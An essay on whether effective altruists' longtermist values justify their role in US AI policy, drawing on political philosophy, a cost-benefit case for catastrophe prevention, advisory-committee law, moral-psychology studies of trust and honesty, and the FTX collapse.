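Jeremy Waldron doubts that anyone can sort acceptable political reasons from unacceptable ones. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people disagree about justice as deeply as they disagree about religion, so a philosopher's list of acceptable reasons is one more disputed opinion. He thinks citizens should settle disagreements through procedures that give each of them an equal say, usually a majority vote among elected representatives. On this view, a longtermist may argue openly from longtermism, but she has to accept the result if she loses.

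In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano adds that people must be able to see that the procedure treats them as equals. Everyone's judgment tends to favour their own interests and background, often without their noticing. A decision will therefore probably neglect the people who were shut out of it, even if those who made it meant well. That is a reason to worry about any small group of similar specialists writing AI rules, whether Coefficient Giving or Meta pays them.

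Equal access doesn't mean equal success, since some arguments are better than others. But money affects who gets a hearing. Suppose a senator's office has time for 20 meetings about an AI bill. Twelve well-funded groups ask for a total of 40 meetings, and three volunteer groups ask for one each. If the office picks requests at random, the funded groups will get about 19 of the 20 meetings. If every group gets one meeting before any group gets a second, the office will hear from all 15 groups. Rawls shared this concern and wanted public funding of elections to free political debate from "the curse of money".

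Opponents also need to see a proposal while they can still change it. The licensing plan that a RAND scientist circulated privately in 2023 did not meet this requirement. Publishing the same plan would have been acceptable.

Fair procedures take time and can produce bad laws, and someone who expects a catastrophe within five years may not want to wait for another round of hearings. But people need a fair procedure most when they disagree about an urgent decision that will bind all of them, because they have no other way to settle it that the losers can accept.

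Procedures protect the public least against company directors. Shareholders usually elect directors, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote and often learn of its release only afterwards. They can contest the release only if a law lets them.

### Being right and being in charge

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an argument that some people use to defend rule by experts: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that the answers exist or that only an elite knows them. Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive, so he disputes the step from knowing to ruling. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks "what makes you boss?" even if you know what the government should do, and he calls the step the "expert/boss fallacy".

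Estlund used the argument against Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks effective altruists are prone to groupthink. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund considered the proposal that economists should get extra votes because they know best. He answered that a reasonable citizen could doubt this, given the history of such claims. As long as her doubts are reasonable, even if they are mistaken, nobody can expect her to accept the economists' extra power as justified.

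The same applies to people who claim to foresee an AI catastrophe. Even if they are right that the risk is 10 percent, a reasonable citizen could doubt them, because no such catastrophe has ever happened and many of the forecasters share a funder. Their forecast gives legislators a good reason to listen and perhaps to act, but it doesn't entitle the forecasters to decide. Congress can give experts some authority, as it does with the officials who approve medicines, and can take it back.

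*Authority and Expertise* gives another reason to doubt that expertise can support a general right to rule. Following an expert helps only if people can tell whom to follow, and in a diverse society different citizens have reason to trust different experts. A voter who thinks AI will cause mass unemployment may trust a labour economist, while her neighbour trusts an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities.

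According to Caplan in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan answers Estlund by arguing that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He claims only that incompetent people don't deserve power over others, not that experts do. This is a fair challenge to legislators who regulate AI without understanding it. But it doesn't show that effective altruists should replace them, and it would be hard to find a test of competence that citizens of every outlook trusted. Other critics say that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy, since reasonable people can doubt majority rule. Estlund replies that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that some people are better judges than others.

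Emergencies seem to be an exception. A passenger who sees that the driver has fallen asleep may grab the wheel without asking the others, because they would agree as soon as they looked and she only needs to steer until the car stops. AI policy is different because people who look at the evidence still disagree, and the rules could last for decades.

Estlund's point also applies to company directors who think their models are safe. A director may be right that the benefits of a new model outweigh its dangers, but that doesn't entitle her to accept the dangers for everybody else.

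### Who may speak for future people

Future people can't vote, testify or dismiss someone who misrepresents them. Longtermists often speak on their behalf, but so do climate campaigners and people who want AI to develop faster. Because nobody can ask future people what they want, one advocate can say they would want a pause in AI development, and another that they would want the cures a pause might delay.

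If humanity survives, some future people will exist whatever a government does about AI, and most citizens accept that they owe these people something. A duty to make sure trillions of people come to exist is more controversial. An advocate who claims to represent "future generations" should say which group she means.

If future people had votes, whoever cast them would have enormous power. A trillion future people with one-thousandth of a vote each would give their representative a billion votes, enough to outvote all 340 million Americans. It would be safer to give them a spokesperson with no power to decide. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't block what they decide. Elected representatives passed the law that gives the commissioner this authority, and they can change it. An effective altruist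 has no such mandate, so she can argue for future people only as any other citizen might.

### A case that counts only Americans

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid this problem by arguing that the United States should spend much more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

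The estimates come from Toby Ord, who put the risks over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent, which is roughly 1.85 percent a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a road accident.

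Shulman and Thornley propose a programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life, a standard tool of American regulators. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's range for this value starts at about $7 million, and its main estimate is $11.8 million.

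The benefit is (*r* × 5/9 × *N* × *v*) / (1 + *d*)¹⁰, where *r* is the fall in risk, *N* is the American population, *v* is the value of a statistical life and *d* is the annual discount rate.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 percent for ten years | $646 billion |
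| Part that goes to Americans alive now | about $517 billion |
| Cost of the programme | less than $400 billion |

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. If the programme lowered the risk by 0.5 points, and the government used its main value for a life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

The argument does well as public reason because it appeals to Americans' interest in staying alive and doesn't count benefits to foreigners. It also uses cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have had to apply to major rules since the Reagan administration. That method isn't morally neutral, and AlgorithmWatch would object that a sum of benefits can't excuse violating someone's rights, but this objection has little force against paying for vaccines and research.

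### Where the risk estimates come from

All three figures behind the 17 percent come from Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can. Shulman and Thornley's 2024 working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley as affiliated with Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Another of their sources on AI, Joseph Carlsmith, worked for Open Philanthropy. A reader who counted these as independent confirmations would be too confident, like the senator whose five experts all learned from the same source.

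Some of the other estimates come from sources with weaker ties to effective altruism. The engineer Martin Hellman put the yearly chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. But AI Impacts, which ran that survey, has also received money from Open Philanthropy, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with the wording of the questions.

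The conclusion holds even if the estimates are well off. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the programme is worth $400 billion if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk over a decade is 1.85 percent, the programme would have to remove only about 3 percent of it. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove a third, which is much harder to believe. Their own figure for the reduction, 0.1 points, rests on their judgement that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours, which they call a low bar. They don't derive it from evidence about each measure.

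The case for most of the spending doesn't depend on forecasts of extinction. The measures they list add up to about $320 billion, and roughly $300 billion of that is for preventing pandemics. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, lowering its yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost per year. A sceptic about existential risk can accept this spending if she thinks the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five.

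Research on AI safety and governance accounts for up to $10 billion, and by the same formula it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave a median 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is about 0.05 percent a decade if the risk is constant. To pay for itself, the research would have to remove only about 3 percent of that risk. The case for funding AI safety research therefore holds even on estimates far below Ord's.

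It doesn't follow that the government should slow AI down, because the $10 billion leaves out the medicines and other benefits that people might lose if development slowed. If a delay would cost Americans $500 billion, it would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 1,300 to be worth it on the cautious assumptions. The disputed estimates therefore matter far more to this decision than to a research budget.

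### What longtermists would add

Counting future people would justify much greater sacrifices. Suppose the programme lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a trillion people might live in the future. If each life is valued at $7 million, with no discounting, the benefit would be $7 quadrillion, more than 200 times what the American economy produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley accept that a government following this reasoning might cut pensions, medical care and parks, or pay researchers large salaries not to develop risky technologies. They say no democracy would keep such a policy.

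Discounting, by contrast, sharply reduces the weight given to future deaths. A death a century from now counts for about one-nineteenth of a death today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and for less than one eight-hundredth at 7 percent. Many people who aren't longtermists would find the higher rate unfair to their great-grandchildren, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give future generations less weight than the public would.

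Shulman and Thornley would have governments also count citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments. Their main example is refuges, where a few survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few people now alive, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build them. But if longtermists persuaded Americans to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

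They also want longtermists to promise not to push governments, even in private, to do more than citizens would pay for. They worry that people will otherwise expect longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" to impose burdens on the present generation. They think longtermists would give up little by promising this, because the best measures against extinction also protect living people and each further measure achieves less. In their example, safer research and early detection would each halve a 1 percent risk, so whichever comes first removes half a percentage point and the other removes only a quarter of a point.

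Shulman and Thornley's argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much protection would be lost by keeping the promise. A longtermist could find even a small loss intolerable, because she counts so many future lives. She will keep the promise reliably only if she also thinks she owes it to her fellow citizens to respect their preferences, which is another reason Shulman and Thornley give.

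### Committees, comments and published reasons

American law already turns parts of these ideals into rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that advise the executive branch and have at least one member from outside the federal government. Such a committee must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. It must also file a charter, announce its meetings and normally open them to the public. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) adds that neither whoever appoints the members nor any special interest should inappropriately influence the committee's advice. A government-wide AI committee could therefore include effective altruists, but it shouldn't consist mainly of them or leave out everyone who shares their concerns.

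The balance rule is weaker than it sounds. The National Academies note that it clearly binds committees created by Congress, but binds those created by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", which the Act doesn't define. Courts have often been reluctant to enforce the rule because the law doesn't specify how to measure balance. GSA's *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011) asks agencies to describe how they will balance points of view. An agency that looked only at members' professions could appoint a lawyer, an economist and an engineer who all depended on the same funder.

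In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of a committee on immunisation and appointed replacements. He had called the old committee a "rubber stamp" for industry (The National Memo, *Judge Rejects RFK Jr's Unfit Vaccine Committee In Sweeping Decision*). The American Academy of Pediatrics sued, claiming that he had chosen the new members because they shared his views (Law&Crime, *'No basis': Judge won't let RFK Jr. duck lawsuit*). In March 2026 a federal judge found that the new committee probably broke the law, partly because Kennedy had skipped the usual screening.

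Robert Malone, one of the new members, called the ruling an "activist judicial intervention" that anyone who believed in "democratic accountability" should scrutinise, according to BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*. Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the government has since appealed. Malone is right that elected leaders may change policy and choose advisers who agree with them. But the Congress that wrote the rule requiring balance was also elected, and a president who dislikes the rule can ask Congress to repeal it. The same would apply to a president who filled an AI committee with effective altruists, or with investors who wanted no regulation.

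The Act doesn't cover advice to Congress, so it would not have applied to the RAND scientist's emails. Open consultation covers more people, because before issuing most binding rules, a federal agency has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and respond to the important ones. A court can strike down a rule if the agency's reasons are arbitrary. This gives opponents a real chance to contest an expert's claims, but the number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

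Publishing the reasoning behind a rule would help most with AI risk. An agency could publish its estimate of the danger, name who supplied it, and say whether the rule would still be worthwhile if the danger were ten times smaller. It could also state how much of the benefit goes to people now alive, so that citizens who reject longtermism could see whether the rule depended on it.

### What each role allows

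The table shows how the three standards apply to each of the four roles. Someone who changes roles takes on the duties of the new one. For example, an adviser who joins an agency takes on the duties of an official, and a company director who lobbies Congress takes on those of an advocate.

| Role | Public reason | Fair procedure | Expertise without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | May argue from any moral view, but should add public reasons when backing candidates or major laws | May campaign hard if opponents can get a hearing too | May warn and persuade, but can't expect obedience for being right |
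| Outside adviser | May explain her longtermism, but her proposal should be worthwhile without it | May draft laws if others can read and challenge the drafts in time | May estimate a risk, but officials decide how much of it to accept |
| Official | May hold any private view, but should justify major laws with public reasons | Should hold open consultations, answer objections and obey the courts | May use only the powers the law gives her, however sure she is |
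| Company director | May run the company by her own values within the law | Should accept outside rules and inspection, since the public can't vote her out | May hold back her own model, but can't accept a grave risk on everyone's behalf |

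## Whether their values differ from the public's and predict conduct

An official may hold any private moral view, but citizens have more reason to worry about her if they reject that view and she acts on it. Pollsters have often asked effective altruists and the public about their values, but hardly anyone has measured whether those values affect how honestly people behave.

### Who answers the movement's surveys

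The movement's 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, with a median age of 31. Seventy percent leaned left, 11.9 percent placed themselves in the centre, 7.3 percent were libertarians and 4.5 percent leaned right. In Gallup's 2024 polling, by contrast, 37 percent of Americans called themselves conservative and 25 percent liberal. The comparison is rough because the movement's survey covers many countries, and "left" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Still, few effective altruists probably share the politics of a Republican senator.

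Rethink Priorities warns that response rates to its survey probably vary between groups. The number of people who answered the gender question fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, so a change in the percentages may only reflect who stopped responding. The share of respondents firmly on the left fell over those two years, and one reader suspected that scandals had driven leftists out. The researchers checked by tracking people who had given the same email address both times. About 75 percent of left-leaning respondents from 2022 didn't reappear in 2024, compared with 85 percent of right-leaning ones, though the right-leaning group had only 79 people. Of those on the left who answered both times, 27 percent had moved to the centre-left.

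The survey averages probably understate how longtermist the movement's members who work in policy are. The most engaged members lean further towards longtermism, and 12.8 percent of highly engaged members were pursuing careers in government and policy, compared with 7.2 percent of less engaged ones.

In the Associated Press' *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, Singer says that AI safety is "not the majority element" of effective altruism. Members surveyed would give longtermist causes only about a third of the movement's resources, which supports him by that measure. But most respondents ranked AI risk highly, so an outsider who assumes that a member cares about it will usually be right.

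Effective altruists' moral views differ from philosophers' as well as voters'. David Bourget and David Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 31 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism and 32 percent towards deontology. In the movement's 2017 survey, the figures were about 65 and 4 percent. Studying ethics therefore doesn't by itself explain why consequentialism is so common in the movement. The movement probably attracts people who already lean towards consequentialism, and it may persuade some others.

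### What the public thinks of effective altruism

Singer claims that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. He cites *The Economist* but gives no figures. The claim depends heavily on who counts as familiar.

In a YouGov poll, 28 percent of respondents said they were familiar with effective altruism, 52 percent said they weren't and 20 percent were unsure. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a forum post about an earlier YouGov poll in which 22 percent claimed familiarity, argues that such figures are far too high. In the researchers' own survey of 6,130 people, 19 percent claimed to have heard of the movement. After the strictest checks of their knowledge, only 2.6 percent seemed to have really heard of it, and the researchers thought even that was probably a little high. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* explains that most people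 who over-claim aren't lying. They don't want to look ignorant, and they say yes if a phrase sounds familiar.

Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 Americans, and 220 say they know of effective altruism. If the true figure is 2.6 percent, only 26 of them do, and the rest may just be reacting to the pleasant words "effective" and "altruism". The pollster could look at the 26 alone, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Whether most people who say they know of effective altruism like or dislike it is therefore weak evidence of what informed people think.

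Rethink Priorities partly avoided this problem in a poll of 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 by also asking people who hadn't heard of the movement about its core ideas. Nearly all of these respondents were positive or neutral about the ideas, and most people who had heard of the movement viewed it favourably. Rethink Priorities has close ties to the movement, so an independent pollster should repeat the poll. The core ideas are also the least controversial part of the movement's views, and someone can approve of giving money where it does the most good but still object to an adviser who counts the interests of a trillion future people.

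### Agreement about AI

The public is worried about AI, whatever it thinks of effective altruists. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 Americans from 31 March to 2 April, 54 percent said they felt cautious about advances in AI and 47 percent felt concerned (people could choose more than one answer). In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent trusted AI little or not at all. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes worsened this year, most sharply among young adults, after improving for two years. Nolan and Forlini write that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, and cite the *Politico* poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

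Majorities also support regulation. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58 percent worried the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried it would go too far. On regulation, effective altruists who want stricter rules are closer to majority opinion than the officials who attack them.

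As with export controls, though, people can want the same law for different reasons. In a February YouGov poll, most Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs. A warehouse worker who fears for his job and a longtermist who fears extinction may both support an AI testing bill. But the worker will lose interest if the bill does nothing about automation, while the longtermist might accept mass unemployment in return for a safer model.

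Foreign aid shows the same gap between policies and values. In a poll that the Rockefeller Foundation published, 90 percent of Americans supported humanitarian relief abroad, and 81 percent wanted to strengthen aid programmes with stricter safeguards rather than eliminate them. These figures may overstate support, because the foundation favours aid and few people like to say they oppose relief. Its president, Rajiv Shah, defended aid as "an investment in our own security and prosperity", a reason a nationalist could accept. In a February poll of 1,551 adults, 55 percent said American values such as democracy and human rights should guide foreign policy more than national interests such as growth and security (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). This suggests that many Americans care about more than national advantage, but it doesn't show that they think a foreigner's welfare should count as much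 as a citizen's.

### Where the values diverge

Longtermism is probably the point on which effective altruists' values differ most from the public's. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity
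- a catastrophe that kills everyone

Nearly everyone ranks them in that order. Schubert and colleagues also asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. A longtermist would choose the difference between the second and third, because only extinction eliminates all future generations. Most participants chose the difference between the first and second. They seemed to be thinking of the people who would die, and killing 80 percent of humanity would already mean billions of deaths.

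More people sided with the longtermists when the researchers reminded them to consider long-term consequences, and most did when they imagined that survivors would build a utopia. So the disagreement partly reflects what people have in mind when they answer. A longtermist could say that the public would agree with her after more thought, but a critic could reply that the researchers got agreement by describing a utopia that nobody can promise.

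Many people who have never heard of effective altruism seem to accept that killing one person can sometimes be justified to save several. Psychologists study this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries for *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions* (2020). Eighty-one percent approved of diverting the trolley, and 51 percent approved of pushing the man. The participants were visiting a website about moral dilemmas, so they may be more willing to push than most people.

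### Two ways to be a utilitarian

Someone who approves of pushing the man may have no interest in helping strangers. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), by Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues, introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures the two attitudes separately. People rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7. Five measure impartial beneficence, the belief that people should help others a great deal and give everyone's welfare equal weight. One of these is that people should feel obliged to donate a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people to help more. One of these is that torturing an innocent person is acceptable if it stops a bomb from killing hundreds.

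A strict utilitarian should score high on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, but in the general public the two were only weakly related. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathetic and to identify with all of humanity, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to be less empathetic and to have more psychopathic traits, such as callousness.

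Effective altruism as MacAskill defines it resembles impartial beneficence, though it doesn't oblige anyone to give up a kidney. Because it allows side constraints, a member can reject instrumental harm completely. A senator deciding whether to fear an adviser would therefore learn more from her score on instrumental harm than from the label "effective altruist". But the score wouldn't cover lying, because the four statements it is based on are about killing, torture, political oppression and other harm to innocent people.

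### Whom people trust

In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested how people react to someone who would sacrifice one person to save others. In five experiments, participants read what another person had said about a moral dilemma, rated that person's character and in some cases decided how much money to entrust to them. Participants rated people who refused to sacrifice anyone as more moral and more trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money.

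Participants also placed more trust in someone who would sacrifice one person to save five if he found the choice hard than if he found it easy. When they knew what the potential victim wanted, they preferred whoever respected his wishes, even if that meant killing him. People therefore seem to object more to a readiness to use others than to a concern for results.

In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Everett and colleagues tested both parts of the scale on 2,086 people. Participants again distrusted people who endorsed instrumental harm. Their reaction to impartial beneficence depended on the relationship. They didn't want a friend or spouse who cared about strangers as much as about them, but they didn't object to an impartial political leader.

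*Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (2021) reports a much larger experiment by Everett and colleagues, with 23,929 people in 22 countries. Participants read about leaders who took different sides on dilemmas about COVID-19. One dilemma, about instrumental harm, was whether to give scarce ventilators to younger patients first. Another, about impartial beneficence, was whether to keep medicines for the leader's own citizens or send them wherever in the world they would do the most good. Some participants rated how much they trusted each leader. Others chose a leader to handle a group's donation to charity, knowing that the leader could keep some of the money.

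On both measures, participants trusted leaders less if they endorsed instrumental harm and more if they endorsed impartial beneficence. The second result conflicts with the nationalist critics' assumption that citizens will distrust anyone who doesn't put them first. But the leaders were imaginary, and the participants gave up nothing by being generous. Voters might react differently to a real president who sent medicine abroad while their own parents were ill. Nobody has run the same experiment with a dilemma about AI.

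### Givers who calculate

People can also dislike a generous act because of how the giver chose it. In *Biased Benevolence* (2022), Kyle Fiore Law, Dylan Campbell and Brendan Gaesser found that people judged it less morally acceptable to help distant strangers than to use the same resources to help someone closer, even when the strangers benefited more. Participants also cooperated less afterwards with someone who had helped the strangers. In *Does Maximizing Good Make People Look Bad?* (2020), Andrés Montealegre and colleagues reported that participants thought less of donors who deliberated about where their money would do the most good than of donors who followed their empathy.

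Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic, gives a reason for this discomfort in the Associated Press interview. She thinks a children's theatre troupe in a small rural community could be "enormously transformational" for a few people, although it would look bad in a calculation. She wants people to give relationships more weight when they think about doing good. Singer might reply that a child who dies of malaria had relationships too. Both would probably accept that someone who gives by formula can seem cold to the people she does not help.

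Coldness matters less in an adviser than in a friend. In *Judging Those Who Judge* (2017), Sarah Rom, Alexa Weiss and Paul Conway found that people rate someone who would sacrifice one person to save many as less warm but more competent. A senator may want competence from the person who explains a safety test to her, but she also needs honesty. None of these experiments measured whether the people participants distrusted were dishonest.

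### Whether the distrusted deserve it

Valerio Capraro and colleagues compared how trustworthy people seem with how they behave in *People Making Deontological Judgments in the Trapdoor Dilemma Are Perceived to Be More Prosocial in Economic Games Than They Actually Are* (2018). They asked participants whether they would open a trapdoor and drop one person onto the tracks to save five, then had them play games with real money. In one game, a player received money from a stranger and decided how much to return. Observers expected the people who refused to open the trapdoor to return more, but both groups returned about the same amount.

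This is the most relevant experiment for anyone who distrusts consequentialists, and it counts against that distrust. But the stakes were small, and keeping the money would have benefited only the player. The game didn't test whether consequentialists would lie for a great cause, which is what critics of effective altruists fear.

Other evidence gives the critics more support. In *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), Daniel Bartels and Pizarro found that people who endorsed sacrificing one person to save many scored higher on tests of psychopathy and of Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. Kahane and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who endorsed such sacrifices tended to be more lenient about business misconduct. However, these people showed no special concern for humanity. Many may simply have been less upset by harm, and such people are unlikely to give away a tenth of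 their income.

Research on exceptional altruists suggests that people can care unusually strongly about strangers without being more willing to hurt people for the greater good. In *Moral Foundations, Values, and Judgments in Extraordinary Altruists* (2022), Paige Amormino, Montana Ploe and Abigail Marsh compared 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 58 similar people who hadn't. The donors agreed more strongly with impartial beneficence, but no more strongly with instrumental harm. Donating a kidney is a major sacrifice, so it is better evidence of concern for strangers than questionnaire answers alone.

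Answers to imaginary dilemmas are also a poor guide to what people do in real ones. In a 2018 study, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants that five mice were about to get an electric shock, and that pressing a button would shock a single other mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

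### What ethics professors do

If moral beliefs strongly affected conduct, professors who study ethics might behave differently from their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They asked about voting, charity, eating meat, phoning one's mother and answering students' emails, and checked some of the answers against records or direct observation. Ethicists had stricter opinions on some subjects, but they did not clearly behave better on any of them.

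The gap was widest for meat. Sixty percent of ethicists said it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45 percent of non-philosophers who had. In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel found that relatively obscure ethics books were about 50 percent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

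Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019 and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most subjects. The exception was meat, which these ethicists condemned more and reported eating less.

These results suggest that a senator can't infer much about an adviser's honesty from the moral theory she endorses. But effective altruists may be more like church members than ethics professors, because they join a community that expects them to act on its ideas. In the 2024 survey, 25.5 percent said they were vegan and 20.3 percent vegetarian. In a 2023 Gallup poll, only 1 percent of Americans said they were vegan and 4 percent vegetarian. People may exaggerate how little meat they eat, and some effective altruists gave it up before they joined. Still, the gap between effective altruists and the public is far larger than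 the gap between ethicists and other professors.

Moral arguments can also change what people do. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students either to a class discussion about the ethics of eating meat or to one about charity, then checked purchases in campus dining halls. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who had discussed meat and didn't change among the others.

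So effective altruists may live by their principles more than ethicists do. This is reassuring if a member's principles include a firm rule against lying, but more worrying if she thinks a lie to Congress could be right.

### The study that is missing

Direct studies of effective altruists have mostly measured their beliefs. In *What Psychological Traits Predict Interest in Effective Altruism?* (2022), Caviola and colleagues measured how willing people were to help distant strangers and how much they cared about helping effectively. Self-identified effective altruists scored much higher on both than members of the public. Those scores don't measure whether effective altruists keep promises or report test results accurately, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing their honesty with anyone else's.

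Psychologists have a simple test of honesty. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, knowing that some numbers pay more. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but a group that reports more winning rolls than chance can explain must include some liars. Participants usually keep the money, but to test what critics fear, researchers would send it to a cause each participant cares about. Who gets the money matters because Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely reported in *Self-Serving Altruism?* (2013) that people cheated more when others shared the gains.

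Suppose 500 effective altruists and 500 other people each roll a die once, and every reported six sends $20 to the participant's chosen cause. If everyone is honest, each group should report about 83 sixes. If the others report 100, about 4 percent of those who didn't roll a six have lied. If the effective altruists report 130, about 11 percent have. That difference would give critics their first direct evidence that effective altruists are more willing to lie for a cause. If both groups reported 100, people who distrust effective altruists for their ethics would have to explain why those ethics had made no difference.

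A die roll for $20 is still very different from a hearing about AI. A better study would collect factual claims that EA-linked advisers, industry lobbyists and civil rights groups have made to legislators. Researchers who didn't know who had made each claim would check it against its source. If serious deception is rare, with rates of 1 percent in one group and 2 percent in another, they would need about 2,300 claims from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. For milder exaggeration, with rates of 10 and 20 percent, about 200 from each would be enough. Hearing transcripts and published reports could supply that many, but private briefings leave no record to check.

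## The record of effective altruists in positions of power

Since nobody has measured how honestly effective altruists behave, both sides argue from well-known cases. Critics usually start with Bankman-Fried, and defenders with warnings about AI that came true. A case counts for or against the movement's ethics only if that ethics helps explain what people did. Often they may simply have wanted money or status, or have been doing what people in politics normally do.

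### FTX

Bankman-Fried's firm Alameda Research traded cryptocurrency, and his exchange, FTX, held cryptocurrency for customers. In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet set off a rush of withdrawals that FTX couldn't meet, because he and three colleagues had let Alameda use customers' deposits. More than $8 billion of customers' money was gone, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. Prosecutors said some of it had paid for political donations and gifts to charity.

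Bankman-Fried was clearly an effective altruist. As a student, he met MacAskill, who persuaded him to take a highly paid job and give the money away. Two of the colleagues who pleaded guilty, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were effective altruists too.

Bankman-Fried talked about ethics more bluntly than most people in the movement. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, with a minor caveat, and would keep taking it. Ten rounds would raise the expected number of Earths by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything survived would be about 1 in 840. Ellison testified at his trial that he didn't think utilitarians could justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal", and that working with him had made her more willing to do both.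 Her testimony is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that consequentialist ideas made someone less honest, though she was hoping for a lighter sentence when she gave it.

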